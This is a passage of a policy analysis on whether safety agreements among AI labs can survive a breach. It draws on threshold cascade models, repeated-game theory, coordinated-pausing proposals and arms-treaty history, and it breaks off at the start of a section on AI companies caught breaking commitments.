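The example adapts a model from the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone who needs to see two rioters replaces the person who needs to see only one, nobody joins the first rioter, and the riot ends with one broken window. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the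 first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds are almost identical. Similarly, the collapse of a safety agreement would not show that most labs had wanted to leave.

A group that is less tolerant on average can even lose fewer labs after a breach. If all five honest labs have a threshold of 2, their average is lower than in either version above, but they all stay after one breach and would all leave after a second. With thresholds of 1, 2, 5, 5 and 5, two labs leave after A does and the other three stay.

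*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states the general condition that a cascade reaches the whole group only if, whenever L members have joined, more than L members have thresholds of L or lower. Anyone trying to protect an agreement therefore needs to create a gap in the sequence of thresholds, preferably near the start. In the first version of the example, paying B slightly more than 5 would keep all five labs in the agreement.

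Real decisions are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 in which people usually followed their thresholds but sometimes acted too early or too late. With an average error rate of about 3 percent, cascades often got past gaps that would otherwise have stopped them. Even when nobody in a group was willing to go first, someone occasionally did by chance. Both effects were stronger in larger groups.

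Such errors make the gap in the six-lab example less reliable. With thresholds of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a single mistaken departure after A's breach would lead the other four labs to leave too. If each of the five labs has a 5 percent chance of leaving by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent.

### Whether the cheater is ahead or behind

Counting defectors treats every breach as equally harmful, but a lab probably loses more when the leader cheats than when a laggard does. In the safer version of the example, B loses 35 to an ordinary defector. If A is the leader and its breach costs every other lab twice the usual amount, complying is now worth 30 to B and 50 to C, so both leave at once. D has then lost 30 because of A and another 30 because of B and C, so it leaves too, and E and F follow.

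If A is instead a laggard whose breach harms the others half as much as usual, even the fragile version holds. B loses 22.5 and keeps complying, and so does everyone else.

If the leading lab is caught cheating, its rivals may also start to suspect that cheating is common, because the leader has the least need to cheat.

This is mildly reassuring, because Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment suggests that laggards may be the most likely to cheat. But a laggard's breach doesn't always do less harm than a leader's. If the agreement exists to prevent an accident, a weaker lab that skips a test for biological risks may endanger everyone as much as the leader would. Cheating may also let a laggard take the lead.

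### Forgive one breach or none?

With more labs, it is more likely that at least one will break the agreement. If each lab has a 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, regardless of what the others do, the chance of at least one breach that year is 14 percent with three labs and 46 percent with twelve, the same as for accidental violations. Over five years, it is 54 percent with three labs, 79 percent with six and 95 percent with twelve. A large group should therefore plan for a breach.

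The labs could agree that any breach ends the agreement, which is a strong threat but lets a single lab destroy cooperation for everyone. If they instead tolerate one breach a year, the agreement lasts longer, but a lone cheater escapes collective punishment.

The table compares the two rules, assuming that every breach is detected and that a lab loses 70 if the agreement collapses, as in the two-lab example. The deterrent value is 70 times the extra chance of collapse that a lab causes by cheating.

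| Labs | One breach ends it: yearly chance of collapse | One breach ends it: deterrent value | Two breaches end it: yearly chance of collapse | Two breaches end it: deterrent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 63 | 1% | 7 |
| 6 | 26% | 54 | 3% | 14 |
| 12 | 46% | 40 | 12% | 23 |

Cheating gains a lab 30, so the strict rule deters it in all three groups and the lenient rule in none. But the strict rule is also far more likely to end the agreement. As the group grows, the strict rule deters less, because another lab may end the agreement anyway, while the lenient rule deters more, because another lab is more likely to have used up the one breach that the group forgives.

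Under the strict rule, better detection deters deliberate cheating, but it also makes the agreement more likely to collapse over breaches that no threat would prevent, such as one by a reckless team. Suppose twelve labs each have a 5 percent chance of such a breach each year. If inspectors catch 40 percent of these breaches, the agreement has a 22 percent chance of collapsing each year. If they catch 80 percent, that chance rises to 39 percent.

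Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled a similar dilemma in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988). Their reciprocators keep cooperating as long as enough of their group cooperated last time. Reciprocators who tolerate many defectors are easy to exploit, while those who tolerate none can protect themselves once nearly everyone reciprocates but struggle to get started, because almost every group they join contains a defector. In the model, the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. The model concerns behaviour that spreads by natural selection, so it applies only loosely to companies that plan ahead. But a new safety agreement has a similar problem if it has to begin among labs that don't yet trust one another.

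Targeted punishment eases the dilemma because the group can penalise a cheater without ending the agreement. If every cheater also pays a fine of 20, the deterrent value of the lenient rule rises to 27 with three labs, 34 with six and 43 with twelve, which is enough to deter cheating in the two larger groups. If every breach is detected, a fine above 30 would deter cheating even without the threat that the agreement would collapse.

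### When the news spreads by contagion

In these examples, everyone learns about a breach at once. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if people see only what happens to them personally. In the strategy Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe, known as contagion, anyone who meets a defector defects against every future partner, which spreads the news that someone has defected. A potential cheater holds back because the defection would eventually spread back to them.

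*Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) explains that the threat of contagious defection sustains cooperation only under two conditions. The prospect of a general collapse must outweigh the gain from cheating first, and people who have met a defector must be willing to defect in turn rather than keep cooperating to slow the collapse. When people meet in pairs, both conditions become harder to satisfy as the population grows, and cooperation becomes impossible in the limit of a very large population.

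Duffy and Xie then kept the population at twelve and varied how many people met at a time. In pairs, one defection takes at least four rounds to reach everyone, because the number of defectors can at most double each round. In groups of six it almost always takes two rounds, and if all twelve meet together it takes one. Faster spread makes the threat stronger, so contagion can deter larger gains from cheating when groups are larger. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can deter a gain worth up to 70 percent of the payoff from full cooperation in pairs, 85 percent in groups of six and 90 percent when all twelve meet. In an experiment with populations of twelve, people cooperated more in groups of six than in pairs.

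Contagion weakens as the population grows and strengthens as each member sees more of the population at once. Adding labs therefore does less harm to deterrence if each lab can observe all the others.

Contagion is a poor way to enforce a safety agreement, however, because labs know who their rivals are and don't need to punish an innocent one. But something like it could happen without anyone planning it. If B privately learns that A is cheating and starts its own secret training run, C may discover B's run without ever hearing about A. The agreement could largely break down before anyone publicly accuses a lab of cheating.

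### Labs that never comply

Some labs might break any agreement, whatever the penalty, because their leaders don't believe in the danger or because a government has told them to win. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, studied how such players affect a large group. In their model, each player has a small chance of being a "bad apple" who always takes the same uncooperative action.

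The other labs can cooperate only if they can push a defector's payoff below the group's average. If they can't, defectors do better than the labs that cooperate. A rational lab can then copy the defectors, and in a large group one more defector hardly changes anything. Every rational lab can reason this way, so cooperation fails even if each lab can see exactly what the others do.

In one example, members of a group choose whether to work for the common good and can send one another money. Cooperation lasts only if those who work earn more on average than those who shirk. Voluntary rewards for working don't achieve this, because the cooperators pay for them and someone who shirks and pays nobody still does better than average. Involuntary fines on shirkers do make cooperation possible.

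Shunning a defector can also work, but not if the defector still benefits enough from what the others produce. This is a serious problem for safety agreements, because a lab that skips its tests is still safer when the other labs' precautions make a catastrophe less likely. The others could exclude it from joint research and meetings, but that would deter it only if it valued them more than what it gained by cheating.

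In the earlier six-lab example, each honest lab earned 90 after one lab cheated. If the cheater earns 130, a fine of 20 still leaves it with 110, and the honest labs can see that cheating paid. The fine has to exceed 40 to leave the cheater worse off than the honest labs.

The theorem applies to large groups, so it doesn't prove that an agreement among six labs would fail. But a larger group is more likely to include a lab that cheats, and under the strict rule the agreement ends as soon as one is caught. Labs outside the agreement are a similar problem, because they race without breaking any promise. A lab that would leave the agreement after seeing one rival race ahead might never join one that excludes DeepSeek.

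The labs also can't always use targeted punishment. Besides the obstacles already described, such as government protection, competition law and penalties that come too late, they may not know who cheated. Power and chip-sales data might reveal a secret training run but not whose it is. The labs could then only punish everyone or no one, which leaves them with collective punishment and the choice between the strict and lenient rules.

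### When a lab sees its rivals stop

A cascade can also work in the agreement's favour, if labs stop racing because they see others stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models when labs stop.

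As in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms profit from their own progress, lose from their rival's, and risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Here, both develop at the same constant speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. The risk lasts until both have stopped, after which they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose one firm has stopped. The other also wants to stop when

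**the growth rate of its profit from further progress ≤ the yearly rate of disaster**

A firm stops when the risk of disaster from further progress outweighs the extra profit, for example when another year would raise its profit by 20 percent but carries a 25 percent risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk would first outweigh the extra profit for two evenly matched firms. Each knows that if it stops there, the other will see it and stop too.

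In this model, the same reasoning extends to any number of labs. Suppose six labs reach that point. If five had stopped, the last would stop too, because continuing alone isn't worth the risk. If four had stopped, either of the remaining two could stop knowing that the last would follow. Working backwards, the first lab can stop because it expects the other five to follow.

That depends on some strong assumptions. Every lab has to see every stop, trust the others to be rational and make the same estimate of the danger. The total danger also has to depend only on the most advanced lab. If each active lab adds to the danger instead, every stop makes racing safer for the labs that remain. Fudenberg and Koh show that the limit is then the point at which a lab racing alone would choose to stop, which can come much later. They suspect that a lab that stops first might even encourage its rivals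 to keep going.

**Delay.** A lab that stops before its rival notices loses ground, and the danger continues in the meantime. If news travels too slowly, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, although there may be others in which they stop. In their worked example, this happens when the average delay exceeds

**(λ − α + β) / (r × α)**

Here λ is the rate of disaster, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β is how fast its rival's progress erodes that profit, and r is the discount rate. If the rates are yearly, the paper's values of λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1 give a limit of 15 years. Raising the discount rate to 0.5 reduces the limit to 3 years. These limits are long partly because the example assumes that disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing.

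Faster news rules out an endless race but creates a smaller problem. Each firm would like the other to stop first, so both wait. Under certain conditions, the upper limit on how far they are expected to go past the safe stopping point is roughly proportional to the average delay in news.

Fudenberg and Koh prove their results about delay only for two firms. With more labs, delays could add up. If labs stopped one at a time, each after confirming that the previous one had stopped, and each confirmation took three months, six labs would need 15 months to stop and twelve would need 33, compared with the 18 months that the race lasts in Gan's model.

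Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational.

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop together or race forever. Neither is willing to stop first and hope the other follows.
- With high trust, stopping first can be worthwhile. The chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks rapidly as trust grows.

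Better monitoring can make firms less likely to stop racing at intermediate levels of trust. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep racing until it has that confirmation, and if both do this, neither stops. But once monitoring is fast enough, a firm can safely stop first because it knows a rational rival will soon follow.

Suppose each firm in the worked example thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. An 8 percent chance is enough only because racing is so dangerous in this example. These specific delays shouldn't guide policy, but they show that a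 modest improvement in monitoring isn't always better than none.

These results about trust also cover only two firms. Distrust probably matters more in larger groups because doubts about each rival add up, as in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's calculation. If a lab in a group of twelve thinks each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of complying, it can be only 31 percent sure that all eleven will comply.

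The model's stops are also permanent, but a real lab can restart a training run. Fudenberg and Koh note that their main limit no longer holds if firms can resume. The threat of resuming could support an earlier stop, but it could also sustain a race beyond the safe point.

### Knowing what the others know

Suppose punishing A works only if all five honest labs cut it off together. If each has an 80 percent chance of privately learning about the breach, the chance that all five know is 33 percent. For the eleven honest labs in a group of twelve, it is 9 percent. Even when all of them know, B may hesitate because it can't tell whether C knows, or whether C knows that B does.

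A public announcement solves both problems, because every lab learns of the breach and knows that the others have learned of it too. Some experimental evidence supports more open monitoring. Duffy and Xie cite work by Camera and Casari (2009), who found that letting strangers monitor one another's choices could raise cooperation significantly.

But a public announcement can also speed up a cascade. In the fragile group at the start of this section, F would tolerate four defectors. If F knows the other labs' thresholds and knows that they have all heard about A, it can predict that everyone else will leave, and may leave immediately. If A is detected privately, B might not find out, and the cascade might never start. Macy and Evtushenko point out that a cascade can stall when the next person in line can't see who has already acted.

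However, keeping breaches secret is a risky way to protect an agreement. It stops the honest labs from punishing A together. If B later learns that inspectors hid the breach, it may also assume they are hiding others. The White House Accord carries this risk because it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

When one lab is caught cheating, an inspector could reduce the risk that others follow by announcing the breach, the penalty and the results of recent checks on the other labs together. Each of the other labs would then learn that the cheater was penalized and that the rest were still complying. This works only if the inspector has checked them recently, which is harder with more labs.

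### Deciding the response in advance

Labs have less to guess about if they agree on a response before anyone cheats. Some labs' safety policies already include clauses about rivals, which can act as published tolerance thresholds. A shared rule could require every lab to stay in the agreement after a first breach while an outside body penalized the violator. If labs believed the rule, it would raise B's threshold from 1 to 2 and prevent the cascade.

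The most detailed proposal of this kind deals with dangerous models rather than cheating. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that if one lab's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, all participating labs should pause work on similar models. The lab that built the model would stop first, and the others would stop after learning of the result. The labs and any outside investigators would then study the danger and add safeguards, and work would resume only once the models met agreed safety standards. During the pause, labs would stop training and releasing similar models and publishing related research, and would restrict access to similar models already in use.

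Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who runs the pause.

| Version | Who tells the other labs | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The lab, by publishing its results | Nobody, though there is public pressure | Each lab for itself |
| Agreement among labs | The lab that found the danger | The other labs, through contractual penalties | The labs together |
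| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They favour the shared auditor as the best compromise between what would be useful and what labs might accept, and think governments should eventually make pauses compulsory. A shared auditor could also reduce the antitrust risk, because the labs would not have to discuss their plans with one another.

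A fixed rule like this helps with several of the problems above. The labs stop on a common signal, so none has to go first and hope that the others follow. The pause is temporary, so one dangerous model doesn't end the agreement. Since every lab pauses, one that reports a danger loses less ground to its rivals than it would by stopping alone.

An agreement to pause doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. A lab could hide a failed test or keep training during the pause. If the agreement is a contract, a lab might continue and pay the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties large enough to make that unprofitable. They also suggest that cloud providers could restrict computing power during a pause, which would be a targeted punishment if it applied only to labs that kept training.

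Labs may also disagree about when the pause should end. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without a binding commitment, the other labs will want to resume before the lab whose model caused the pause. If one lab resumes early, the rest could follow one after another, so labs probably need an outside body even more for deciding when to resume than for deciding when to stop.

A lab could also abuse the rule by triggering a pause dishonestly, whether it is a leading lab trying to hold back competitors or a trailing lab trying to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent testing and whistleblower protection, since faking a failed test would probably involve several teams. Even if nobody abuses the rule, more labs mean more false alarms, so a large group needs a more reliable test, or a quick second test before everyone has to stop.

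## What did members of arms treaties do after one of them cheated or left?

Arms treaties provide about a century of cases in which one member cheated or left and the others had to respond. The treaties have ranged in size from two members to nearly 200.

### Catching a violator and answering the violation

In the early 1960s, the American debate on arms control was mostly about how to detect violations. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé argued that detection was not enough, because a government that is almost certain to be caught will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A high chance of detection (p) therefore does not deter cheating if the loss that follows (L) is small.

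Roberts explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001) that Iklé expected little from most responses to a violation. People around the world soon forget it. Economic and political sanctions work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and they are hard to sustain because the injured country often has other plans it doesn't want to risk. The injured country can also rebuild the weapons it gave up, but that only returns both sides to where they would have been without a treaty.

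The two-lab example shows why the threat of returning to an open race may not deter cheating. Suppose lab A gets nothing out of the agreement, so complying is worth 60 to it, the same as an open race. Cheating unnoticed is still worth 130. If lab B responds to a detected breach by racing, A gets 60, the same as if it had complied. Even with a 90 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 67 on average, so A cheats. If A also had to pay a fine of 20 when caught, it would comply once the chance of detection passed 78 percent.

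Iklé therefore thought that the response had to leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. The injured country would have to spend more on defence and accept the risk of a faster arms race, and potential violators would have to believe it was willing to do both. The legal scholar Andrew Blandford argues that such penalties have been common since the Second World War. When states broke security commitments, their rivals armed, formed alliances against them and refused informal cooperation.

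### Four treaties

| Treaty | Members | What happened | How the others knew | What they did | Did the treaty survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 2 | Russia built a banned missile | American intelligence | The United States left | No, it ended in 2019 |
| Interwar naval treaties | 5, then 3 | Japan left and built oversized battleships | Japan gave notice of leaving but hid the ships | The rest raised their limits together | Until war began in 1939 |
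| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 | Iraq, North Korea and Iran hid nuclear work, and North Korea left | Inspectors and other members' intelligence | Sanctions, negotiations and military force | Yes |
| Mine Ban Treaty | About 165 | Five members left | They announced it | Nearly all the others stayed | Yes, with fewer members |

The collapse of the smallest treaty and the survival of the two largest are poor evidence that large agreements are more durable, because the treaties differ in much more than size. A banned missile in Europe directly threatened the other side's allies, whereas most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were never going to build a nuclear weapon. A treaty may attract many members because most of them give up little by joining. The large treaties also differ from each other in enforcement, since the most powerful states have an interest in stopping the spread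 of nuclear weapons.

States also differ from AI labs in that they have armies and no government above them, while a lab answers to courts and regulators, can go bankrupt and can lose its staff to a competitor. The treaty cases are more useful for showing how members respond to a breach than for estimating how many members an agreement can have.

### Two members: a banned missile

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia took over the treaty's main obligations after the Soviet Union broke up.

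In July 2014, the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. An American government statement, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), dates the missile programme to at least the mid-2000s, so Russia went most of a decade without facing even a public accusation.

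Russia denied the accusation and claimed that American missile launchers broke the treaty, according to a timeline by the NTI (2019), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. The programme continued, and in March 2017 an American official confirmed that Russia had begun deploying the missile.

The Carnegie Endowment (2014) argued that the United States should not retaliate in kind for Russia's violation of the INF Treaty, and suggested improving the ability to track and intercept cruise missiles in Eastern Europe. This would have cancelled Russia's gain and kept the treaty. Instead, the United States gradually prepared to build similar missiles. It began research that the treaty allowed in 2017 (Department of Defense, 2019), and Congress approved $48 million for such work in fiscal year 2019 (Arms Control Association, *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*).

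On 2 February 2019, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and Russia suspended its own participation the same day. The treaty lapsed six months later, on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service.

With two members, the injured one knew who had cheated and could respond without waiting for anyone else. But its strongest penalty under the treaty was to end it, which also freed Russia to build the missiles openly. Russia had presumably decided it could accept that. This is the case Iklé worried about, in which a violator doesn't value the agreement enough to fear losing it.

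A treaty between two rivals can also fail because of a third country, which a count of its members leaves out. President Trump justified leaving the INF Treaty partly by pointing to China, which had never signed and had many missiles of the banned type. Similarly, an American lab may cheat on an agreement because of competition from DeepSeek, even if DeepSeek isn't part of it.

### A few members: raising the limits together

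In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and number of their battleships. Japan resented having to keep a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the treaty.

The other members did not try to punish Japan for leaving, which it had a legal right to do. The American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, expressed regret in *Statement of the Secretary of State* (1934). In a telegram that the State Department later published, an American delegate at the London naval talks advised against blaming Japan for a lawful act. According to a message from Paris in the Northern Advocate's *FULL SECURITY* (1934), France had never liked the treaty and was glad that Japan had ended it, though France would not have done so itself.

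Britain, France and the United States then signed the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* without Japan. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the limit on their guns from 16 inches to 14. They knew that Japan might build bigger ships, so they wrote their response into the treaty in advance. The gun limit would go back up to 16 inches if any member of the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit went up.

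For the size of ships, the treaty had what became known as the escalator clause. It worked in four steps:

1. A country outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits.
2. A member that thinks its security requires bigger ships tells the other members exactly how far it wants to depart from the limits, and why.
3. The members consult and try to keep the departures as small as possible.
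4. Three months after the first notice, each member may depart from the limits, subject to whatever they have agreed.

The members had trouble with the first step because Japan kept its plans secret. In December 1936, the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that foreign naval attachés thought Japan might build 50,000-ton battleships, and that Britain had information about tests of 18-inch guns (Grew, 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). Early in 1938, Time reported that the three members had formally asked Japan whether it was building 46,000-ton ships. Japan refused to give details.

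Hull conceded in a telegram to London, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom* (1938), that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He still wanted to use the clause, because Japan's refusal to share information was a threat to American security. France could not confirm the reports either, and urged the United States and Britain to keep most of the treaty in place, according to an American diplomat's account of a meeting in London (Johnson, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*).

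The suspicion was correct, but the estimates were too low. In November 1937, Japan had begun building the first of two battleships of more than 60,000 tons, with guns of about 18 inches.

Hull had asked for no upper limit. On 30 June 1938, after three months of talks, the three countries agreed on a limit of 45,000 tons. The British navy minister told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure all three would accept, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 for now (Hansard, 1938). Germany, which had a separate naval treaty with Britain, accepted the new limit the same day. The Soviet Union followed in July (*NAVAL POLICY*, Timaru Herald, 1938), and Italy joined the 1936 treaty in December (*NAVAL TREATY*, Auckland Star, 1938).

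The members responded to Japan in different ways. France said it would keep its battleships below 35,000 tons unless another European country exceeded that limit, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *NAVY STRENGTH*. France's response depended on who was building the ships, because a Japanese battleship in the Pacific threatened it much less than an Italian one in the Mediterranean.

The escalator clause let members respond to a rival's ships without abandoning the treaty. A similar clause could help prevent the cascade described in the previous section. In the six-lab example there, B left because one defector had lowered the value of complying from 100 to 55, and staying was only worthwhile above 60. Suppose the agreement required three months of testing, and a clause let every member cut that to two months after a rival skipped its tests. If this recovered 10 for B, complying would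 be worth 65, so B would stay and the other labs would have no reason to leave.

The drawback of the clause is that every member becomes less careful, including those the rival hardly affected. A member that wants looser rules may also exaggerate what a rival is doing. The United States used the clause without firm proof, which shows how little evidence might be enough. Required consultation and a waiting period limit the damage, but three months is a long time in a race that may last 18 months.

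The clause was also a weak deterrent. It let the members match Japan's ships but imposed no other penalty on Japan. And it applied only to countries outside the treaty, so the members could not invoke it when one of them cheated.

Italy seems to have cheated on the older Washington treaty, which was still in force in 1936. According to the hobby blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, an explosion in August 1936 forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into the British base at Gibraltar, where dockworkers could tell it was far heavier than Italy had declared. They reported this, but the British Foreign Secretary never raised it with Italy. The source is weak, but the episode fits Iklé's expectation that an injured country may let a violation pass for the sake of other policies.

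The 1936 treaty did not last long enough to fully test the escalator clause. It allowed members at war to suspend their obligations, and Britain and France went to war with Germany in September 1939.

### Many members: who finds out, and who acts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear facilities. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) explains that until 1991 inspectors looked only at facilities that states had chosen to declare, and often inspected those cursorily. Finding secret facilities depended on members' own intelligence services.

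Other members' intelligence mattered in all three of the best-known cases.

- **Iraq** ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. Its full extent came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors, who also drew on intelligence from other governments.
- **North Korea** gave inspectors an account of its plutonium in 1992 that did not match their samples. American satellite photographs then pointed to waste sites it had not declared.
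- **Iran** built an enrichment plant that an exile group exposed in 2002. The United States, Britain and France revealed another in 2009.

Most of the treaty's 190 members had no means of finding a hidden plant, and a few with satellites and spies did much of the detecting.

A government that detects a violation may also keep it to itself. Carnegie and Carson studied 13 cases in which countries secretly pursued nuclear weapons after 1967, including some countries that had not joined the NPT. In five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990), the United States hid what it knew. In the other eight, including North Korea and Iraq after 1990, it shared its information.

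Their explanation is that publicity can spread violations in two ways. A neighbour that learns of a secret weapons programme may want weapons to defend itself. And countries that learn cheating is more common than they thought may worry less that cheating will hurt their own reputations. So the United States had reason to hide a violation when it couldn't get the violator to stop and others were likely to follow. If either condition was missing, it did better to go public.

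Israel is their clearest example. By 1969, American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that if this became widely known, Arab states would seek weapons or Soviet nuclear protection, and countries elsewhere would be less likely to join the NPT. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." The United States agreed to stay quiet as long as Israel did.

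All 13 cases fit the theory, though the sample is small and Carnegie and Carson had to judge from documents what officials expected. A country that expects its discoverer to keep quiet has less to fear from discovery, which weakens deterrence. Silence also makes the other members less sure that no one is cheating when no cheating is reported. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less freedom to choose what it publishes, such as an international organisation, might help. For AI labs, this is a reason to require auditors to report breaches, rather than let the auditors or a government decide case by case.

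When a violation doesn't threaten most members of a treaty, few may want to punish it, even if everyone knows about it. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq. He says large treaties depend on a few especially interested states to organise a response, usually the United States. But he thinks the treaties make it easier to build a coalition once such a state takes the lead, and that the harsh terms imposed on Iraq in 1991 would not have been possible without them.

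Members can also avoid acting by disputing the evidence. Roberts describes how unconvincing American accusations, such as claims in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical weapons, made allies doubt later ones. He also suspects that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in a punishment. Two years after he wrote, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. This severe targeted punishment, based on a false accusation, gave other members good reason to doubt later accusations.

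### Why nobody followed North Korea

North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, but suspended the withdrawal before it took effect. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci believed that sanctions had helped change North Korea's mind. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. No other member has left.

For decades, people had expected nuclear weapons to spread more widely than they did. The New York Times reported in 1970 that American officials feared Israel's bomb would put pressure on India, Japan and Sweden to build their own, as Carnegie and Carson note. India, which never joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. But Japan and Sweden joined the treaty and stayed in it. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general warned that the erosion of the treaty could become irreversible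 and lead to a cascade of proliferation.

Several things probably raised the other members' tolerance thresholds. A North Korean bomb changed nothing for most of them. The two with the most to fear, Japan and South Korea, had an American promise of protection, which they might have lost by building weapons. South Korea and Taiwan had both pursued weapons secretly in earlier decades, and Carnegie and Carson list them as countries the United States expected to be able to stop. Leaving would also have brought little immediate benefit, because a country needs years to build a weapon and faces sanctions, or even an attack, in the meantime.

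A lab that leaves a safety agreement may start to benefit within weeks. It also has no ally that will protect it from competitors in return for keeping to the agreement, although a government or chip supplier could offer something similar by favouring labs that comply.

Iran is now the most likely second country to leave the NPT. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined later that month, and both countries attacked Iran again in 2026. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to state-run Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in Iranian society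 and among its leaders in November.

Iran had not left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as of 23 November. That day, the head of its parliament's national security committee said that lawmakers were ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leaders decided on it (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars*, 2026). The bill may be partly a bargaining tool, but one senior lawmaker has questioned what use the treaty is after the attacks (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026).

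If a member expects punishment whether it stays in the treaty or leaves, it has little reason to stay. Once it leaves, inspectors lose their legal right to enter. A severe penalty can therefore make the violator's later actions harder to detect, unless the violator can regain normal treatment by complying.

### When neighbours leave together

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make or stockpile landmines designed to be set off by people. Russia never joined, and used such mines on a large scale after invading Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five gave formal notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which is also a member, said it was suspending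 its obligations.

The five left because of what a country outside the treaty was doing, not because another member had cheated. The treaty had no equivalent of the escalator clause, so they could not lay mines on one border while staying bound by the rest of the treaty.

The order of the departures does not prove that one caused the next, although they look like a cascade. All five countries faced the same threat at the same time, so each might have left even if the others had stayed. The joint recommendation suggests that they influenced one another, at least because leaving together let them share the criticism. Norway also borders Russia and stayed, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable.

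Almost no country outside the region left the mine ban treaty in response. The treaty has kept about 160 members largely because most of them are far from the region, and neither Finnish nor Russian mines endanger countries such as Portugal or Peru.

The main reason to be careful about taking comfort from large treaties is that their members are spread around the world, and a breach usually threatens only a few of them. Leading AI labs, by contrast, compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, so one lab's breach can hurt all the others at once. Six labs, or even twelve, may have more in common with the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty than with the 160 that stayed.

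## What has happened when AI companies were caught breaking commitments?

AI companies have published many safety promises since 2023, and outsiders have caught them breaking several. The table lists the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Company and date | What it had promised | Who found the problem | Time to discovery | Cost to the company | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
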